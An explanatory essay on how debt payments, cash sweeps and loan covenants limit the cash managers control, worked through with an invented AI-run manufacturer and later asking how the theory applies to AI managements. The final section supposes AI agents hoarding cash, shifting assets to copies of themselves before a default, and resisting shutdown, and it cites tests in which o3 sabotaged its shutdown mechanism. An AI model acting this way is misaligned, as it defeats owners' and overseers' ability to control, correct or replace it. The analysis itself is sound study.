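# Debt payments and loan covenants as limits on the cash an AI management can keep

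## Debt payments, covenants and AI-run firms explained

A company that earns more cash than it can usefully invest can pay the surplus to its owners, pay down its loans, leave it in the bank or spend it. In most large companies, managers who own little of the business make that choice. Financial economists call the surplus free cash flow, which Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined as the cash left once a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers have reasons to keep that cash, because a bigger company gives them more to command and their pay tends to rise with sales. Jensen pointed to the oil companies of the 1970s and early 1980s, which kept spending after their industry needed to shrink. Mobil bought a retailer, Exxon bought an office-equipment maker, and the buyers' shareholders lost money on such deals.

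Borrowing removes some of a company's choice about paying out cash, because it then owes debt service, meaning interest and scheduled repayments, on fixed dates. Jensen argued that this commits managers to pay out future cash more firmly than a promised dividend can. Lenders also ask for covenants, which are promises to do, or not to do, something other than pay.

An AI-run firm is one in which AI agents make the investment, borrowing and payout decisions, even if it still has human owners or directors. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own, for example by placing orders or moving money. Agents don't earn salaries or promotions, so they lack some of the reasons human managers have for wanting a bigger company. But an agent instructed to raise sales or keep the business going has a use for all the cash it controls, including cash the owners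 would rather have back. It may also overrate its own projects. This argument is based on how such a firm would work, not on any record of AI managements hoarding cash, and owners might avoid the problem by writing better instructions.

Three parties have a stake in the surplus. The AI management decides what to do with it day to day. The human owners hold the shares and receive whatever remains after everyone else is paid. They, or directors they elect, may keep the right to approve big decisions or to replace the agents. The lenders have a claim to a fixed sum. Tung explains in *Do Lenders Still Monitor?* that a lender gains little when a risky bet pays off, and so concentrates on what could go wrong. Owners and lenders both lose when management wastes cash, but owners without a better use for it would like it paid out as a dividend, while lenders would like it kept in the firm, where it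 can repay them.

### One loan, clause by clause

Marlow Pumps is an invented manufacturer run by AI agents. Its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, the usual measure of earnings in covenants) is $50 million a year. It borrows $200 million for six years from a syndicate, a group of lenders who share one loan, and spends all of it buying back shares. If Marlow had kept the money, the loan would at first have given the agents more cash to spend. The clauses below are also invented and are much shorter than real ones.

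| Part of the contract | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Interest | The Borrower shall pay interest every quarter at the reference rate plus 4%. |
| Scheduled repayment | The Borrower shall repay $10 million at the end of each year and the balance at the end of year six. |
| Cash sweep | After each year-end the Borrower shall put half of its Excess Cash Flow towards early repayment. |
| Limit on dividends | The Borrower shall not pay dividends or buy back shares, beyond $2 million a year. |
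| Limit on investments | The Borrower shall not buy stakes in other businesses or lend to them, beyond $5 million in total. |
| Limit on capital spending | The Borrower shall not spend more than $12 million a year on plant and equipment. |
| Limit on asset sales | The Borrower shall sell assets outside its ordinary trade only at a fair price, and shall repay the loan with the proceeds unless it reinvests them within a year. |
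| Limit on new debt | The Borrower shall not borrow more if its total debt would then exceed 4 times EBITDA. |
| Financial test | The Borrower shall keep its total debt at or below 5 times EBITDA at the end of every quarter. |

Real borrowers agree to much the same terms. When Shutterstock, the stock-photo company, borrowed $280 million for an acquisition and general purposes, it described in its filing "customary" covenants limiting debt, investments, asset disposals and "restricted payments", such as dividends and share buybacks.

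Most corporate loans carry a floating rate, so the amount of each interest payment varies, though the payment dates are fixed. With the reference rate at 4%, Marlow owes $16 million of interest and $10 million of scheduled repayment in its first year, for total debt service of $26 million.

A cash sweep sends a set share of leftover cash to early repayment of the loan. PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer*, a guide to the market in loans to heavily indebted companies, puts the usual share at 50 to 75% and says lenders often drop the requirement once debt falls below an agreed multiple of EBITDA. The amount swept also depends on how the contract defines leftover cash. According to *Leveraged Finance 101*, a handbook from the law firm Simpson Thacher, the calculation typically starts from net income, adds back charges that used no cash, adjusts for money tied up in stock and unpaid bills, and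 subtracts capital spending and other permitted uses of cash. Borrowers bargain hard over each subtraction and over whether it comes before or after the sweep percentage is applied. For example, if Marlow voluntarily repays $2 million of its loan during the year and the sweep is 50%, subtracting the repayment before applying the percentage reduces the sweep by $1 million, while subtracting it afterwards reduces the sweep by the full $2 million.

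The dollar allowances in Marlow's limits on dividends and investments are baskets, exceptions that permit a set amount of an otherwise forbidden action. Many contracts add a "builder basket" that grows with the company's profits, commonly by half of cumulative net income. Some bond contracts also let a company reassign an old dividend from one basket to another, which frees up room in the first. The clause on asset sales requires all net proceeds to go to repayment unless the company reinvests them. Simpson Thacher says companies typically have 12 to 18 months to do so, plus another six if they have committed to a purchase by then. Management can usually avoid the repayment by finding something useful to buy.

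Loan covenants cover the borrower and its "restricted" subsidiaries, but a company can designate a subsidiary as unrestricted, which exempts it from nearly all of them. The clothing retailer J.Crew moved valuable intellectual property that had been collateral for its lenders into unrestricted subsidiaries. Lawyers would class this as a liability management exercise, a transaction in which a troubled borrower uses the wording of its debt contracts to raise money or reorder its lenders' claims outside bankruptcy.

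### Maintenance and incurrence covenants

Marlow's last two clauses both compare debt with EBITDA, but they apply at different times. The quarterly test is a maintenance covenant, which the borrower must pass at every reporting date. The limit on new debt is an incurrence covenant, which applies only when the borrower takes a specified action, in this case borrowing more.

Suppose that a year into the loan Marlow owes $190 million and its annual EBITDA has fallen to $36 million, so its debt is 5.3 times EBITDA. Marlow has broken the maintenance covenant, even though it has paid every bill on time and signed nothing new. If the contract had only limited new debt, Marlow would not be in breach, and the agents would only have to stop borrowing.

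The ratio depends on what the contract counts as EBITDA. An add-back is an item that the borrower may add to the figure, such as a one-off restructuring charge or savings it expects from a merger. If Marlow can add back $4 million of expected savings, its EBITDA rises to $40 million, the ratio drops to 4.75 and Marlow passes. Lenders often cap such add-backs or set a deadline for the savings to appear. Still, the borrower's management calculates the figures and certifies them to the lenders, so at Marlow the AI agents calculate the figures that their own freedom depends on.

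Many loans have no maintenance covenant. Paul, Weiss' *Covenant Lite Loans Overview*, a law firm guide, uses PitchBook data to put these "covenant-lite" loans at about 89% of outstanding US leveraged loans (loans to riskier or heavily indebted companies) at the end of 2023. That figure overstates the borrowers' freedom because, as Tung points out, the banks in such a deal often hold a separate loan that does have a maintenance covenant. Carta's *Loan covenants in private credit* (2025), from a company that sells loan-tracking software, reports maintenance covenants in two-thirds of private deals under $250 million and in only 7% of those above $500 million. A borrower of Marlow's size should probably expect a maintenance covenant.

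### From breach to waiver

When Marlow fails its test, it has to notify the lenders through a bank that handles payments and paperwork for the whole syndicate. Loan contracts call this bank the "administrative agent", but "agent bank" is less likely to be confused with an AI agent.

Marlow is now in technical default, meaning it has breached a covenant without missing a payment. According to Practical Law (2019), a legal reference service, breaching a full maintenance covenant is normally an immediate event of default, meaning a failure that entitles lenders to act under the contract. The lenders may then accelerate the loan by demanding all $190 million at once. Under standard wording in the contract database Law Insider, the agent bank does this by written notice at the lenders' written request.

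Marlow does not have $190 million, and most borrowers in its position wouldn't either. A company whose lenders accelerate will generally file for bankruptcy, where the lenders may well recover less than if they had waited. So the right to accelerate serves mainly as a threat. Tung compares covenants to tripwires, because a breach brings the lenders in to look at the accounts and forecasts, and the management has to justify its plans. The lenders then usually agree to overlook the breach (a waiver) or to change the terms (an amendment). In return, they may require a fee, a higher interest rate, a partial repayment or more collateral. A borrower that expects a breach can ask for relief before the test date and avoid the default.

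Some loan contracts, mostly those of companies owned by private equity firms, include an equity cure, which lets the owners fix a failed ratio by putting in new money. At an AI-run firm, this would involve the human owners again, because the agents can ask for the money but cannot supply it.

Most of these decisions, like most changes to a loan's terms, need the consent of the required lenders, usually a simple majority of the syndicate counted by the amount each has lent. Changes to the interest rate, repayment schedule, final due date or collateral generally need every lender's consent, although PitchBook notes that some contracts require only 67 to 80% for changes to the repayment schedule or the release of collateral. When one contract combines a bank loan that has a maintenance covenant with a covenant-lite loan, normally only the banks vote on waiving the covenant.

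The owners have no vote among the lenders. Whoever signs for the company acts for it as borrower, and at Marlow that is the AI management unless the directors have reserved the power for themselves. The AI management and a bare majority of the lenders could therefore agree to loosen a limit the owners were relying on.

### Which clauses force cash out

Most loan covenants do not take cash away from managers. A limit on dividends, for example, protects lenders by keeping cash inside the firm, or inside what Simpson Thacher calls the "credit box", where it remains available to pay them. Only debt service and sweeps force cash out. A clause that claims the proceeds of asset sales is a sweep, but it leaves the firm a way to avoid paying.

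In its first year, Marlow earns EBITDA of $50 million, pays $6 million in tax and spends $8 million on worthwhile machinery, which leaves free cash flow of $36 million. Debt service takes $26 million of that. The remaining $10 million is Excess Cash Flow, and the sweep takes half. The agents therefore have to give up $31 million, whatever they would prefer, and $5 million is left in the bank. The covenants let them pay the owners at most $2 million of this but don't require them to pay anything. If an owner asks for the whole $5 million, the agents will refuse, and they can truthfully say that the lenders insist on it.

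The scheduled payments are also harder to bargain away than the sweep, since changing them generally takes every lender's consent. The sweep tends to shrink or lapse as the company pays down its debt, which is when management has more cash to itself. Management can also shrink the sweep by buying equipment, because the contract subtracts all spending on machinery, while Jensen's definition of free cash flow subtracts only worthwhile spending. Suppose Marlow's agents use their full $12 million allowance for plant and equipment, and the extra $4 million goes on machines the firm does not need. Excess Cash Flow falls from $10 million to $6 million, and the sweep falls from $5 million to $3 million. The limit on capital spending does not itself pay out any cash, but without it the agents could have bought enough equipment to eliminate the sweep.

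## Theory: how debt and covenants commit managers to pay out cash

Marlow's lenders collected $31 million in the first year to get their own money back. Jensen claimed that owners should welcome such payments for reasons of their own. Earlier theory had explained corporate borrowing mainly by tax, as Stulz recounts in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025). In that theory, interest reduces a company's tax bill, so the company borrows until the saving no longer outweighs the risk of financial trouble, and a company with no tax to save has no reason to borrow. Jensen and William Meckling offered a reason in 1976, based on who owns the shares. In 1986 Jensen added another, the "control hypothesis", that debt is useful because it leaves managers with less cash to spend.

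### Why a debt binds and a dividend doesn't

A company can pay out its surplus cash today, as a dividend or by buying back shares, but this doesn't commit it to paying out the surplus it earns next year. Managers can announce a "permanent" increase in the dividend, but Jensen called such promises weak because the company can always cut the dividend later. The penalty for a cut is a fall in the share price, often a large one, which Jensen thought fitted his theory because a cut leaves managers with more cash to waste. But the fall hurts managers only through the shares they own, or if it attracts a buyer who replaces them.

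Suppose the company issues bonds to shareholders in exchange for their shares. The former shareholders now have a right to interest and principal on fixed dates, and they can take the company to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay. Managers who would have cut a dividend to fund an acquisition now have to make these payments. Stulz is slightly more cautious, calling debt "likely more binding" than dividends or buybacks.

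Paying out free cash flow usually means cancelling projects and closing units, and the people who work on them resist. Jensen argued that the danger of missing a debt payment helps managers overcome that resistance. He also thought that more debt than a company could carry for long could be useful after a hostile takeover, because it can force the company to drop its expansion plans and sell divisions that are worth more to somebody else. The proceeds then bring the debt down to a normal level.

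This commitment depends on the company not keeping the money it borrows. Jensen specified debt "without retention of the proceeds", a condition that Marlow met by spending its whole loan on buybacks. Share prices gave Jensen's argument some support. He and Clifford Smith had summarised more than a dozen studies, and he reported that most deals that raised a company's debt relative to its shares, such as swapping bonds for shares, raised the share price over two days, by between 2.2% and 21.9%. Deals that lowered relative debt mostly reduced the share price, by up to 9.9%. When companies simply sold new debt for cash, prices fell slightly, though not always by enough to rule out chance.

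Four oil companies in the mid-1980s show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Phillips, Unocal and Arco bought back 25 to 53% of their shares, raised their dividends and cut capital spending, and their shareholders gained 20 to 35% of market value. Diamond Shamrock cut its dividend by 43%, bought back only 6% of its shares and added $100 million a year to its exploration budget. Its market value fell 2% on the day of the announcement.

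None of this proves that the gains came from controlling managers. Jensen conceded that tax explains part of the price rises, but noted that swaps of preferred shares for common shares also raise prices and have no tax effect. Investors may also read a buyback as a sign that managers think the shares are cheap. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and such a threat moves share prices by itself.

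Jensen did not expect debt to help every company. A fast-growing company with more good projects than cash has no free cash flow to waste. It has to go back to investors regularly, and each time bankers, analysts and buyers examine its plans, and the price buyers offer shows what they think of those plans. He expected debt to matter more in companies with large cash flows and few prospects, and most in companies that ought to shrink. Such companies can lose large sums. Stulz cites a 1993 estimate by Jensen that General Motors spent $100 billion more on research and capital equipment during the 1980s than it gained in value.

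### A company with $70 million to spare

Suppose a mature company has EBITDA of $100 million a year and $30 million of projects that are worth more than they cost. Before tax, its free cash flow is $70 million. It borrows $500 million at 8%, pays all of it to shareholders, and agrees to repay 1% of the loan each year and to give the lenders half of any cash left over.

| First year | $ million |
|---|---|
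| EBITDA | 100 |
| Good projects | −30 |
| Free cash flow | 70 |
| Interest, 8% of $500 million | −40 |
| Scheduled repayment, 1% | −5 |
| Left before the cash sweep | 25 |
| Cash sweep, 50% | −12.5 |
| Left with management | 12.5 |

Before the loan, managers had $70 million a year to use as they liked, and now they have $12.5 million. They could still reduce the cash sweep by buying equipment, as Marlow's agents could.

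If the loan also bans dividends and buybacks, the last $12.5 million stays in the firm even if managers want to pay it to shareholders. Owners who worried only about waste would instead want a clause requiring the company to distribute its leftover cash.

The commitment also weakens as the company repays the debt. By the end of the year the debt has fallen by $17.5 million, to $482.5 million. Next year's interest is $38.6 million, so $26.4 million is left before the sweep and managers keep $13.2 million after it. The change is small each year, but it continues until the company borrows again and pays out the proceeds.

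Two variations on this example show why Jensen attached his conditions. If the company had kept the $500 million, it could have paid the first year's debt service eleven times over from that cash, and the loan would have placed no constraint on managers for a long time. If it had $100 million of good projects instead of $30 million, it would have no free cash flow. After debt service it could pay for only $55 million of them, and would have to raise the other $45 million from outside or give up projects that would have made its owners richer.

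### Why managers would agree to it

Managers who want their firm to grow have good reason to avoid a loan like this one. When they need money they would rather sell new shares, because shareholders cannot demand payments and don't impose covenants. Jung, Kim and Stulz (1994), in *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*, argued that the risk of losing control pushes managers towards debt. Selling shares without a good use for the money gives outsiders a reason to try to take control, and dilutes the votes that managers and their allies hold.

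They tested this on 192 share issues and 276 bond issues by US companies between 1977 and 1984. Companies that sold shares despite poor investment opportunities had larger share price falls than other companies that sold shares, and they later invested more than similar companies that had issued debt. Both results are consistent with managers using shareholders' money to keep growing. Share prices changed little, on average, when companies issued bonds.

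If that is right, the strength of the commitment depends partly on outside pressure. A management that nobody can remove has little reason to accept a tight loan. When it does borrow, it has reason to bargain for looser covenants than the owners would choose, because tight ones put its jobs at risk.

### Owners who are also lenders

Borrowing creates new conflicts between lenders and shareholders over payouts and, when a company is in trouble, between lenders of different rank over who should bear the loss. Jensen described how "strip financing" reduced these conflicts in leveraged buyouts (takeovers financed mostly with debt). In strip financing, investors buy a company's riskier securities in roughly equal proportions. For example, someone who takes 5% of the junior debt also takes 5% of the preferred shares and 5% of the common shares.

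He compared two companies that differ only in their financing. One has only shares. The other has a lot of debt and sells all its securities in strips that investors cannot split up. Investors as a group have a claim to the same cash in both. If the first company's managers withhold dividends to spend the money on bad projects, its shareholders get no new powers. If the second company's managers do the same, they miss payments on one security after another. Each missed payment gives the holders another right, such as a seat on the board or the power to take the company into bankruptcy, so they can replace bad managers sooner.

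The strip holders also have no reason to fight each other, because each owns the same fraction of every claim. If the shares gain at the expense of the junior debt, the total value of each holder's claims doesn't change. Jensen thought such a company need never go through formal bankruptcy, because its investors could agree on a reorganisation privately.

Strict proportions were hard to keep in practice because US tax rules denied the deduction for interest on debt held that way, and banks could own only limited amounts of equity. Safe senior debt could stay outside the strip, since its holders had little conflict with other investors. Jensen also wanted top managers to hold more of the shares than a strip would give them, and in buyouts they often held 15 to 20%.

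Borrowing makes those large stakes possible, which is the reason for it that Jensen and Meckling had given ten years earlier, and this reason doesn't depend on payouts. Suppose the company with the $500 million loan is worth $800 million in all. Without debt, a manager with $20 million could own 2.5% of it. With the loan, the shares are worth only $300 million, and the same $20 million buys 6.7% of them. The manager then loses nearly seven cents of every dollar wasted instead of two and a half. Very few buyouts had ended in bankruptcy when Jensen wrote, but he said a proper test of the arrangement would need more time and another recession.

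### Which projects the debt lets through

Jensen's paper gives no formula for how much a company should borrow. Hart and Moore (1995), in *Debt and Seniority*, worked out the amount by asking which future projects a manager could finance.

The manager in this model always wants to invest, whether or not the project is worth it. The existing business brings in y1 in cash in the first period and y2 in the second. The company owes d1 in the first period and d2 in the second. A new project costs i in the first period and returns r in the second. Interest is zero, to keep the sums simple.

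After paying the first debt the manager has y1 − d1 in hand. New investors will put up money against whatever remains in the second period once the company has paid the old debt, which ranks ahead of them. That is y2 + r − d2. The manager can fund the project if these two sums together cover its cost, which gives the condition

y1 + y2 + r ≥ d1 + d2 + i

The company's total future earnings must cover its existing debts plus the cost of the project. Suppose the business brings in $70 million in each period and the project costs $30 million.

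| Debt due in period 1 | Debt due in period 2 | Lowest return at which the manager can fund the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing: even a worthless project goes ahead |
| $70 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| $70 million | $70 million | $30 million |
| $70 million | $90 million | $50 million |

When the debt equals the cash that the existing business will produce, y1 + y2 and d1 + d2 cancel out. The condition becomes r ≥ i, so the manager can fund only projects that return at least what they cost. The manager still wants to fund the bad projects, but nobody will finance them. With $20 million less debt, the manager could fund some bad projects, while $20 million more would prevent the company from funding a project that costs $30 million and returns $40 million.

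The condition applies only where the manager needs outside money. If all $140 million fell due in the second period, the manager would have $70 million in the first and could spend $30 million of it on a worthless project without asking anyone. To prevent this, payments must fall due when the cash comes in, as regular interest payments do.

Seniority matters for a similar reason. If new lenders could rank ahead of the old ones, they would lend against all the second-period cash and the worthless project would go ahead. Lenders demand covenants against new senior debt to protect themselves, and these covenants also restrain a manager who wants to build too much. Shares don't provide this protection, because a company can issue debt that ranks ahead of them. Hart and Moore showed that when a manager will take on both good and bad projects, there is a best amount of debt and a best mix of senior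 and junior claims.

### When nobody knows next year's cash

Setting debt equal to future cash flows requires knowing what those cash flows will be. In a 1990 model, Stulz examined the case where shareholders don't know. Managers in the model invest every dollar they can get, so they invest too little when cash is short and too much when it is plentiful. Jung and colleagues concluded from this that debt restricts managers in the same way whether they are pursuing good growth or building an empire.

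Suppose the $500 million company's EBITDA can be $60 million, $100 million or $140 million. All the figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | Bad year | Ordinary year | Good year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Debt service | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Good projects funded, out of 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Left before the sweep | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| Left with management after the sweep | 0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |

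In the bad year, half the good projects go unfunded unless the company can raise outside money, which it probably can't with debt at more than eight times EBITDA. In the good year, managers have a surplus of $32.5 million that they can spend on projects that aren't worth funding. More debt would reduce that surplus but leave even less money for good projects in the bad year, and less debt would have the opposite effect.

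The sweep eases the problem because it takes nothing in the bad year and most in the good one. In principle, a 100% sweep would take every dollar of surplus without taking money needed for good projects. But managers would then gain nothing by holding back on spending, so they would have a strong reason to spend the cash before the lenders could count it.

Steadier cash flow helps more. Stulz notes that risk management, such as fixing prices in advance, increases the benefit of debt. If this company were certain to have a cash flow of $100 million every year, its owners could set debt service at $70 million, which would remove the whole surplus and leave enough cash for the good projects. *Managerial discretion and optimal financing policies with cash flow uncertainty*, a later paper that builds on Stulz's model, similarly predicts that a company should borrow less as its expected earnings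 become more uncertain.

Owners must weigh the control that debt gives them against some further costs. Shareholders of a heavily indebted company can gain by taking bad gambles, since lenders bear much of the loss. They may also put off a good project because part of the benefit would go to lenders. In the model of Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025), that delay counteracts the manager's tendency to invest too early. Bankruptcy takes money and time even when the business survives. According to Jensen, a company has the right amount of debt when the cost of adding a little more equals the benefit.

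### What covenants add

Debt service takes cash on the payment dates. Between those dates, a company can sell a factory and give the money to its shareholders, or take on new debt that ranks ahead of the old. Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, examined how bond contracts deal with such actions. They started from the premise that when a company might fail to repay, its shareholders can gain from actions that reduce the value of the company as a whole. Covenants prohibit some of those actions.

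Covenants can also stop a company from making an investment or raising money that would have been good for everyone, as Nash et al. (2003) explain in setting out Smith and Warner's "costly contracting hypothesis". Mansi, Qi and Wald point to another drawback, the expense of negotiating and enforcing the terms. Under this hypothesis, a company weighs each clause and chooses the terms that make it worth the most.

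*Are Bond Covenants Priced?* reports lower promised yields on corporate debt that carries covenants, so lenders seem willing to accept a lower rate in exchange for the protection. But a lower rate doesn't make the debt cheaper overall. Hiemann's *Covenants, Interest Rates, and the Cost of Debt* (2020) shows that strict covenants with a low rate suit some borrowers and loose covenants with a high rate suit others, so the rate alone is a poor guide to which company got the better deal.

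Smith and Warner describe a conflict between lenders and shareholders, with managers acting for the shareholders, while Jensen describes one between shareholders and managers who act for themselves. Covenants written to protect lenders have mixed effects on the conflict Jensen describes. A limit on acquisitions restrains a manager who wants a bigger company, even if the lender wrote it for another reason. A limit on dividends leaves more cash under the manager's control, as it did at Marlow.

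### Control that moves to the lenders

Because no contract could list everything a company should do in every situation, Hiemann models a covenant as a rule about who decides. When conditions change after a company borrows, someone has to choose a response, such as switching to another product or buying new technology. The borrower chooses if the financial measure in the covenant is above its limit, and the lender chooses if it falls below. Hiemann finds that the best contract has a stricter covenant and a lower interest rate when the borrower can do more than the lender to change the risks of the business after signing.

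The idea that control of a business should depend on its results goes back to two theories of the early 1990s. Aghion and Bolton (1992) considered an entrepreneur who values running the business for its own sake and an investor who cares only about money. With permanent control, the entrepreneur may keep a failing business open, while the investor may close one that the entrepreneur values more than the cash from closing it. It can be better for the entrepreneur to keep control when the business does well and for the investor to take over when it does badly, which is roughly how a debt contract works.

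Dewatripont and Tirole (1994) explained why control should pass to lenders after poor results. Lenders' caution usually means less spending, fewer new projects and more asset sales, all of which managers dislike. Managers therefore have a reason to avoid poor results and keep the more relaxed shareholders in charge. The evidence from company records that Hiemann reviews fits this account at least in that borrowers tend to cut capital spending after a breach.

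A lender can be too cautious. Suppose a company in breach of a covenant owes $50 million. It can close now and raise $50 million, or carry on and end up with either $90 million or $30 million, with equal chances. Carrying on is worth $60 million on average, so it is better for the company as a whole. But the lender would then receive either $50 million or $30 million, an average of $40 million, so it would rather have the certain $50 million. If the lender has the power to decide, it closes the company, which loses $10 million of value on average.

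### Why lenders give way

The two sides can avoid that loss by changing the terms. If the company agrees to owe $75 million instead of $50 million and the business carries on, the lender receives either $75 million or $30 million, an average of $52.5 million. The shareholders receive $15 million or nothing, an average of $7.5 million. Both do better than they would if the company closed. This is the basic reason lenders so often overlook a breach. The fee or higher rate they charge for doing so is their share of the value that the deal saves. The talks take up managers' time and delay decisions. If they cost more than the $10 million at stake, the parties have nothing to gain from them and the lender closes the company.

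How strict a covenant should be at the start depends partly on whether the parties expect to renegotiate it. Gârleanu and Zwiebel (2009) studied managers who know more than lenders about whether a future investment will shift value from lenders to shareholders. As Hiemann summarises their result, this information gap generally makes it best to give control to the lender. A lender with more control than it needs can give some back after examining the project, whereas a lender with too little would have to buy control from a manager who knows better what it is worth. On this argument, the parties write tight covenants expecting to relax them later, so a waiver doesn't mean that the covenant has failed.

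Whether a waiver also serves the owners depends on what the lenders stand to lose. Suppose Hart and Moore's company, which will earn $140 million over the two periods, owes $160 million and wants to spend $30 million on a project that will return $40 million. Without the project, its lenders will get $140 million. If they let a new lender provide the $30 million and rank ahead of them, they will get $150 million, so they should agree. If the project would return only $20 million, they should refuse, because they would get $130 million. These lenders bear the gains and losses, so they make the decisions a sensible owner would.

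Now suppose the company owes only $100 million, and its manager needs a waiver of a spending limit to put $30 million into a project that will return nothing. The company would still have $110 million afterward, enough to repay the lenders in full, so a small fee should be enough to get their consent. The shareholders, who have no vote on the waiver, would pay for both the project and the fee. This is a problem for Jensen's argument, because a company with plenty of free cash flow often has lenders who feel safe. An investor holding a strip would refuse the waiver, since the loss would fall on that investor's own shares.

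Owners could instead make debt harder to renegotiate by borrowing from several lenders. Hart and Moore's argument already relies on widely held debt, and Bolton and Scharfstein (1996) worked out how the number of creditors affects bargaining. A manager who has the cash may still refuse to pay, expecting a lender to accept less than it is owed because a forced sale of the assets would bring in even less. A single lender may well accept. Settling with several creditors costs more, so refusing to pay becomes less attractive and the commitment firmer. But when the company really has no money, the same difficulty may keep creditors from agreeing on a rescue that would have left them all better off. Bolton and Scharfstein concluded that the best arrangement balances the risk that managers refuse to pay against the risk that rescues fail.

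They also analyzed voting rules, which can matter as much as the number of lenders. A syndicate of 50 lenders that decides by simple majority is easier to renegotiate with than one in which every lender has a veto. If the $500 million loan had the same voting rules as Marlow's, every lender would have to agree to change the $45 million of debt service, but a majority could waive the $12.5 million sweep.

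## Theory: which assumptions still hold when the manager is an AI

Economists developed the theory that debt restrains managers with human managers in mind, who have careers to protect and can lose their jobs to someone else. AI agents may not fit that description. Legal scholars and economists have started to ask how AI agents respond to contracts and penalties, but they have seldom considered loans, so most of the comparison between human and AI managers under debt is still theoretical.

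| What the theory assumes | Human manager | AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chose the debt, or pressure forced the manager to choose it | A founder chooses it before selling, or managers choose it to fend off a hostile bid | Owners may choose it, or leave the agents to negotiate it |
| Default costs the manager something | A job and a reputation | Perhaps control of the firm, perhaps nothing |
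| Lenders can bring in a different manager | The successor is another person | The successor may be a copy |
| Lender and manager want different things | They work for different firms and answer to different people | One AI model may act for both |
| Changing the loan is costly | Talks are slow and many lenders must agree | Agents might settle in minutes |
| The firm is mature | It has large cash flows and few good projects | It may be young and growing fast |

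### Debt that the manager chooses

In Hart and Moore's model, debt stops a manager from funding bad projects. Either a founder chooses the debt before selling the company, or managers choose it under threat of a takeover. Hart and Moore conceded that their manager, if free to choose, would take no debt.

Zwiebel (1996), in *Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment*, modelled managers who choose to take on debt. They want to build empires but will lose the company in a takeover if they waste too much, and debt makes their promise to limit waste believable. Thomas and Wang (2008), in *Too Able To Commit*, set out a two-year version of the model, illustrated below with invented figures.

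A company's existing business brings in $50 million a year. Each year the manager can take on a project that loses $20 million, and there is a 35% chance that a project gaining $20 million is also available. The manager enjoys running the company, especially with a new project under way. The manager therefore takes the good project if there is one and the bad project otherwise, and the company makes $44 million a year on average. For $8 million, a raider can take over and install new managers, who start no projects and make $50 million every year.

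| Average result, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Cost of takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager stays, no debt | 44 | 44 | 0 | 88 |
| Raider replaces the manager | 50 | 50 | −8 | 92 |
| Manager stays, $40 million due after year 1 | 57 | 44 | 0 | 101 |

Without debt, the raider gains by taking over the company. With $40 million due at the end of the first year, a bad project would leave the company with only $30 million, so it would default and the manager would lose the job before the second year. The manager therefore waits for a good project, which raises the company's average result and makes a takeover unprofitable. In the second year, the manager has no later year in the job to lose and goes back to taking bad projects.

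Debt works this way only for managers of middling ability. If *e* is the cost of a takeover and *r* is the gain or loss on a project, a manager's chance of a good project has to lie between ½ − *e*/2*r* and ½ − *e*/4*r*, which here is 30% to 40%. The raider removes managers below that range whether or not they borrow, and doesn't try to remove managers above it.

For an AI-run firm, *e* may be very small or very large. If the owners can swap the agents by changing a setting, *e* is close to zero and the range disappears. Debt then serves no purpose, because the owners remove any management whose projects lose money on average. If removing the agents is close to impossible, they have no reason to borrow. In the example, once a takeover costs $40 million, even the worst manager is safe without debt. An AI management would choose to restrain itself with debt only where removing it is possible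 but expensive, for instance where thousands of small shareholders would have to act together.

Even if an AI management borrowed voluntarily, it would do so on its own terms. The manager in Zwiebel's model borrows to stay in charge and wastes money again as soon as it is safe to. Hart and Moore suggest that managers may also willingly issue senior debt when investors will not provide money on any other terms, but such a loan adds to the cash that management holds. Owners who impose the debt can insist that the proceeds go to them, set payment dates that match the cash coming in, and keep the right to approve later changes. An AI that negotiates its own loans has no reason to ask for any of these terms unless instructed to.

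### What an AI would lose in a default

In Zwiebel's model, a manager gives up a bad project because another year in charge is worth more to them. For a person, being in charge brings pay and standing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies Jensen and Meckling's theory of agency costs to AI agents, concludes that owners cannot use incentive pay to align an agent's aims with their own, partly because nobody can specify an objective completely and partly because the agent acts on information its owners never see. If an AI management is to lose anything by defaulting, it has to be something other than pay and standing.

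In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. They argue that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal, and would lose them if the company lost its assets. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious, only to change its plans when an action makes its goal harder to reach, as agents already do when a tool fails. On this view, agents instructed to raise Marlow's sales have good reason to avoid a default that would end their control of Marlow, and perhaps more reason than a human chief executive, who could run another company.

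The argument weakens if other copies of the AI manager can pursue the same goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins who are each content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing one twin doesn't deter the pair, and the one facing punishment may first give her property to her sister. Similarly, AI agents running Marlow could move its best assets to a second company run by copies of themselves and then let Marlow default.

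Nobody knows yet which copies an agent would treat as interchangeable with itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that this was their only copy and would never run again. This suggests that the wording of instructions affects what a model acts to protect, though the tests did not involve debt and a model may resist shutdown only to finish its task.

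An agent may also have nothing to lose by wasting money. Zwiebel's manager wastes it in the second year because there is no third year. An AI model whose owners are about to replace it with a newer one is in much the same position, unless its goal extends to what happens after it is replaced.

Owners or regulators could give an AI manager something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests registered capital or insurance against the damage an agent may cause, bank accounts that deactivate when they are empty, and charges for computing power. These measures can work against a lender, because an agent that stops running when its account reaches zero has another reason to hoard the cash that debt is meant to extract.

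Reputation is harder to reproduce for an AI manager. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that after an agent's verified breach, everyone dealing with it should restrict what it can do with them in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has made amends. Lenders already treat defaulters similarly. But a damaged record restrains an agent only if it cannot start again under a new name, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that AI agents lack the "identity friction" that human accountability depends on.

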